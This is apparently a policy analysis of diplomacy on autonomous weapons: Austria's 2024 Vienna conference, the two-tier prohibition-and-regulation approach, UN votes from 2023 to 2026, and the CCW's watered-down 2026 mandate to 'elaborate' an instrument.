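The chair wrote that human control "must prevail in the use of force". A person making a legal judgement about an autonomous weapon needs to understand the system, the conditions in which it may operate and the outcome to expect. If nobody can adequately understand a weapon or limit it to a specific context, nobody can control it, and its use would not be lawful. The chair used the phrase "meaningful human control" only once, when warning that very fast weapons may not allow for it.

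The passage on accountability repeats the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The chair added that people are accountable for the use of force because they make informed moral decisions about it. The chair also called for "effective governance" to prevent a gap in accountability, but did not describe what that would involve.

The chair called targeting people "a most pressing ethical issue" and warned that biased data could lead to grievous errors, especially against groups that already face discrimination. Article 36 misquoted the phrase as "the most pressing ethical issue", a stronger claim. The chair did not recommend a ban on weapons that target people in this passage.

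In the passage on security, the chair repeated Austria's warnings about armed groups, an arms race and wars becoming easier to start, and also mentioned escalation when machines react to other machines. The chair did not estimate how likely any of these risks was.

The main policy proposal is the two-tier approach, on which the chair saw "strong convergence". States would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot use in accordance with international law or that are "ethically unacceptable", and would regulate all others. Several states already regard any weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war as prohibited, so they can accept the legal ground for prohibition without changing their position. The ethical ground could extend the ban to a weapon that existing law allows.

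Other records do not show the same convergence on ethics. Summarizing governments' views two months later, the United Nations (2024) reported that many states supported the two-tier approach, but it described the prohibitions only in terms of international law. In den Bosch's August draft for the Geneva group also based its prohibitions on the laws of war. He recorded broad support for the general approach but substantive differences over how to develop it.

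In the summary's final sentence, the chair affirmed "our strong commitment to work with urgency" for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". The summary does not contain the words "treaty" or "binding". Austria left out "binding" even when describing the joint call by the Secretary-General and the ICRC president for a "legally binding instrument". Austria may have chosen the looser wording to make the text easier for other governments to support.

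### Twenty states sign on

Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary. Twenty, including Austria, had done so when the UN published the summary in its report of 1 July 2024. Three were NATO members (Albania, Belgium and Hungary), and none was a nuclear-armed state. The report describes the twenty as associated "thus far", so others may have joined later.

Only twenty of the 144 states that attended associated themselves with the text, and some of Austria's closest partners did not. The twenty included five of the eleven states that introduced the 2023 General Assembly resolution (Austria, Belgium, Costa Rica, Ireland and Sri Lanka) and only one of the five regional hosts, Costa Rica.

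This does not necessarily mean the others disagreed with it. Governments had less than four weeks between the conference and the UN's deadline for submissions, and some gave their views in other ways. The Philippines and Sierra Leone, for instance, joined twelve other governments in a separate submission.

### Austria's proposal, applied to one weapon

Austria was more explicit in its national submission, where it called for a legally binding instrument and described 2026 as an appropriate target date. It considered existing law fully applicable to autonomous weapons but not sufficiently developed. It also wanted the rules to cover human rights and criminal law, because it thought people were very likely to use the weapons outside armed conflict. Austria's parliament had backed negotiations in an all-party motion on 17 April 2024.

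Austria's version of the two-tier approach has two prohibitions and requires meaningful human control over every autonomous weapon that remains legal. An example of how this might work is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an army programs one to attack any adult who appears, to its camera and heat sensor, to be carrying a rifle, and nobody confirms the target after launch.

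If the munition sometimes mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle and its makers cannot work out why, it would probably fall under Austria's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot explain or predict. A version with a known error rate might fall outside the ban if the army used it only in a small area and for a short time.

The other prohibition covers systems that select and attack people in a manner that violates their dignity as well as "the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience". Austria did not say whether every attack that selects people by sensor profile does this. If every such attack does, the munition would be illegal however accurate it was, but if only some do, an army could argue that its own munition was acceptable because it killed only armed fighters. The ICRC's proposal avoids this dispute because it would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people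 directly.

Suppose the army won the argument. The munition would then be legal, but its user would have to meet three conditions for meaningful human control:

1. The user must understand how the weapon functions. In this case, they must know that it recognises the shape of a rifle and cannot recognise hostile intent.
2. The user must assess the context, including whether hunters, police officers or armed villagers might be nearby.
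3. The user must then set any limits that this assessment requires on duration, area, number of engagements and types of target. They might allow the munition to search one valley for twenty minutes and strike once.

Austria also expects the user to be able to assess the foreseeable effects on legal and moral grounds. That would be difficult here even with tight limits, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They may still be holding rifles, and the munition cannot distinguish them from soldiers who are still fighting.

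If the army programmed the same munition to attack only radar transmitters, the prohibition on targeting people would not apply. A user who knew there was no civilian radar in the area and no civilians close to the target could meet the three conditions much more easily. Austria would still require a new review if the software changed, for example through machine learning.

### The summary and the Humanitarian Pledge

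In 2014 Austria had issued its political commitment, the Pledge, separately from the chair's summary. In 2024 it combined the two in one document.

| | Humanitarian Pledge, 2014 | Chair's summary, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Austria, in its national capacity | The conference chair, who switches to "our" for the commitment |
| What they promise | To work to fill the legal gap on nuclear weapons and to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them | To work with urgency for an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons |
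| Whether other states can sign on | Yes; 127 eventually did | Yes; 20, including Austria, had done so by July 2024 |
| Whether it names a forum or date | It names the NPT review and the UN as places to present the evidence, but no forum or deadline for negotiations | It reports the call by others to finish by 2026, but sets no deadline of its own and names no forum for negotiations |

The numbers of supporters are not directly comparable, because states had much longer to endorse the Pledge. But the single text may also have deterred some governments, because supporting the commitment meant associating themselves with a document that also covered bias, the arms race and the ethics of targeting people. At a later Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, a pledge titled *Autonomous Weapons Systems* offered states and national Red Cross societies the same commitment, in almost the same words,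 without the rest of the summary.

Austria also sought less in 2024 than it had with the Pledge, which aimed to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. A government with autonomous weapons could accept the two-tier approach and still keep some of them.

The conference produced no treaty, draft treaty or mandate to negotiate one. Delegations held no votes and did not agree on a definition, and Klare reported that they reached no conclusion on exactly how to regulate the weapons. The summary doesn't mention a follow-up conference, whereas the Oslo meeting had ended with Mexico's offer to host the next one.

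### Praise and objections

Campaigners welcomed the result. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said support for negotiations was reaching "unprecedented levels". Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) presented the high attendance as clear evidence of a growing consensus on binding rules. But governments that opposed such rules also came, so attendance cannot show this. A better measure is Article 36's count of more than 110 states that had by then spoken in favour of a legally binding instrument.

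The summary still fell short of what some campaigners wanted. In *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, Minor (2024), speaking for Article 36, urged willing states to start negotiations in a forum where a "highly militarised minority" could not block them. She also asked for a specific ban on systems that target people. The chair included neither proposal. In their accounts of the conference, Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots did not criticise these omissions and focused on what states should do next.

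Some governments objected to any work outside Geneva. The United Nations recorded warnings from several states that parallel processes could be counterproductive and fragment the work. Their concern applies to the Vienna conference, although they were not referring specifically to it. The summary's main proposal, the two-tier approach, was not new, since the expert group had already recorded convergence on it in 2023.

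Several other states saw advantages in a more inclusive discussion, especially if it supported the expert group. Attendance figures lend some support to their argument, since only 75 CCW parties took part in the group's August session, about half the number of states that came to Vienna. In den Bosch, who had the most reason to worry about a rival process, acknowledged the conference's contribution when he briefed the group that month.

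## Whether the support became treaty negotiations

The chair's summary from Vienna reached all UN member states in August 2024, as one of about ninety texts in a report the Secretary-General released at the General Assembly's request. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) counts 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups.

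Austria and 27 co-sponsors put forward a second resolution, 79/62, which the Assembly adopted on 2 December 2024. It provided for informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to every UN member, to consider the Secretary-General's report. It did not include a mandate to negotiate because, according to Human Rights Watch, a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. The Assembly decides by majority, so those states could not have blocked a mandate alone. The sponsors of the nuclear resolution had pressed ahead in 2016 despite 38 votes against it in the First Committee, but Austria and its partners evidently preferred a weaker text that nearly everyone could support.

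Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That was well below the 144 in Vienna, even though the General Assembly had mandated the consultations. The 2025 resolution did not provide for a second round. It only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and called on the CCW's parties to finish the text their expert group in Geneva was drafting, with a view to future negotiations. Stop Killer Robots found this extremely disappointing, but understood it as an attempt to support the group without prejudging its outcome.

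On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. Løvold (2026), who writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a Geneva group that campaigns for a treaty, reported the vote in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

### The votes since 2023

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Main request |
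|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the Geneva text |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Count not available by 5 December | Negotiations in the CCW |

The full Assembly voted on the First Committee's resolutions on 3 December 2026, according to *核禁条約参加呼びかけ/９年連続 国連総会決議/日本は反対* (2026) in the Japanese newspaper しんぶん赤旗. As of 5 December, no count was available for the autonomous weapons text, so the 2026 vote can be compared with other years only at committee level.

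Support in the committee barely changed. Each year, 91 to 93 per cent of the states recorded were in favour, and the 2026 total was one vote below that of 2023. The full Assembly's total rose by 14 between 2023 and 2024, which allowed campaigners to speak of a record, but much of the rise may have been due to attendance, since the 2023 text had won 164 votes in committee before it got 152 in the Assembly. The real change was in what governments voted for. In 2023 they asked for a report, and in 2026 about as many asked for negotiations, though the word "instrument" still allowed for a non-binding document.

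The most important switch was by the United States. It voted for the 2023 resolution and was not among the opponents or abstainers when the Assembly voted in 2024, but it voted against in 2025 and 2026. The reversal followed Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 and was part of a wider pattern. On the day of the 2025 vote, the United States also opposed resolutions on AI in nuclear command systems and on military AI in general, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

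Israel moved in the same direction, from abstaining in 2023 and 2024 to voting against in 2025 and 2026. North Korea had abstained in the 2023 committee vote, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and has since voted against. India moved the other way. It opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second, and neither opposed nor abstained in the Assembly's 2025 vote. China abstained in the full Assembly all three times. Russia and Belarus have voted against every year.

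### A text to negotiate from

Meanwhile, the expert group in Geneva had been working on the document these resolutions mentioned. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in August 2024 and revised it from session to session. The text covered what counts as an autonomous weapon, what to prohibit and what to regulate. Stop Killer Robots warned early on that it carried little weight, since states did not have to adopt the final version.

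The CCW was hardly functioning by then. Its annual meeting in November 2024 was informal because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next year's meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will.

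Supporters of a treaty still organised inside the expert group. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, which considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and were ready to begin them within the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that another 26 countries took the same position in March 2026, and that by September Brazil was speaking for 47. Counting individual and group statements together, it found that 76 states supported negotiations on the basis of the text. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the 128. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in a high count, but it lists the statements it counted.

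On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, including a set of elements for a possible instrument. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report "significantly watered down" but considered stronger action in November still possible. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened widely supported provisions during the last session. The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text from before that session, so the count does not necessarily reflect support for the adopted version.

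In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a new protocol in 2027. The talks would take 25 days over three sessions, and the negotiators would submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. Four of the seven had also led the push for nuclear ban negotiations in 2016, but this time they proposed to negotiate in a forum where any state can veto a decision.

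Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's Review Conference, circulated a slower version on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

### How the mandate shrank

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's speaking rights. He told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and that delegates worked informally all week.

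The talks on a mandate took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of the wording, though from a campaigner's point of view:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Delegations had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
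3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. That night, the proposal became an ordinary protocol. It then became an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, though states would presume it to be a protocol. Later that presumption disappeared as well.
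5. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028.

Most of the public anger was about the verb "elaborate", but that word need not rule out a treaty. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, which states adopted five years later. Unlike the cybercrime mandate, however, the CCW mandate does not name a convention as the goal. It names only an instrument, and the majority had given up the word "protocol" before Russia made its last objections. A government could spend two years in the new talks and still maintain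 that it had only ever agreed to work on voluntary guidelines.

Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also included criticism from campaigners. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said governments were putting the problem off for another two years.

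Earlier CCW mandates partly support Nakamitsu's view. In 2021 the parties agreed to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). In 2026 they agreed for the first time to work on the instrument itself. But the campaigners are right about what most governments had wanted and failed to get. Consensus still applies, so any party can prevent the talks from producing anything by 2028. The Secretary-General and the ICRC president had asked states to finish a treaty by 2026, but that year was ending without negotiations on one.

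Russia and the United States did not give the same explanation. According to Løvold, delegates told one another that the head of Russia's delegation lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This would explain why the delegation could not agree that night, but not why Moscow had sent it to Geneva without such instructions. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. Before the conference, Løvold asked the US State Department about Schialer's draft, and it replied that it did not comment on ongoing negotiations. Both governments had previously said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. The Associated Press gave a simpler motive, that leading developers such as Russia and the United States want more freedom to build these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel to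 the states whose opposition weakened the agreement.

### Should supporters leave the CCW?

In the nuclear case, supporters used their majority in the First Committee to obtain a mandate for talks in which delegates could settle disputes by vote. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons won four votes there, all by larger margins, but used none of them to obtain such a mandate and left the drafting to the CCW each time. The 163 votes of October 2026 were therefore only for a request to the CCW, where Russia could block it three weeks later.

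Supporters of a treaty had reasons to stay in the CCW. Some of their large majority probably depended on the choice of forum, since Britain, Australia, Canada, Italy and Japan had all defended the CCW in Vienna. Even the 47 states that Brazil spoke for wanted negotiations "within the CCW". A resolution setting up a separate negotiation would lose some of these votes, though it might still pass. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, more than the 113 that voted in the full Assembly to mandate the nuclear talks. It is unknown how many of the 130 would support an instrument without the major powers.

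Those who want to stay argue that a treaty without the main developers would bind only countries that do not need to be restrained. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, for example. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because only nine states have nuclear weapons, while dozens could soon buy or build cheap armed drones that choose their own targets. A treaty among those states would restrain future buyers and shrink the market for exporters, but it would not restrain Russia, the United States or Israel, whose weapons are the most likely to be used in the next few years.

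Supporters of a separate process answer that the veto guarantees failure. This is an overstatement, since the CCW did ban blinding lasers. But its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, and two of the leading developers of autonomous weapons now vote against even a call to negotiate. Belgium, which had joined the seven-state proposal, warned in October 2026 that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW.

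They also argue that a treaty can influence states that never join it. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the best test, because willing states negotiated both outside the CCW. The United States joined neither, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991. But that restraint began six years before the landmine treaty, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine.

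Several states have also left the treaties. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which had joined neither treaty, and they argued that its war against Ukraine had put them in more danger. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty.

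These departures suggest that a ban is hardest to keep where a member faces a hostile neighbour outside it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all abstained on the 2024 resolution, and Poland abstained again in 2025. The two-tier approach would let them keep many autonomous weapons, so they would have less reason to leave than they had with a complete ban on mines. But Russia would still be free to use the weapons they had given up.

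The withdrawals do not show that the CCW would work better. Russia is a party to the CCW's protocol on mines, which restricts them but does not ban them all, and it has still laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Most members of the landmine treaty have also stayed in it. In December 2025, when several states were already leaving, the General Assembly adopted a resolution promoting the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with only Russia voting against and 19 states abstaining.

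Since the Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026, Løvold has written that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now act elsewhere. Rauf told Deen that the most committed governments were increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW remained blocked. The model would be the Oslo Process, the talks outside the CCW that produced the cluster munitions treaty. Rauf said that nobody had yet launched such a process for autonomous weapons, and that whether anyone did would depend on what the CCW achieved in 2027 and 2028.

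Such predictions warrant caution. After the failed Review Conference of 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, thought a process outside the CCW was "now likely" and looked like the only way to make substantive progress. Five years later, Austria and its partners went back to the CCW with a proposal for a protocol.
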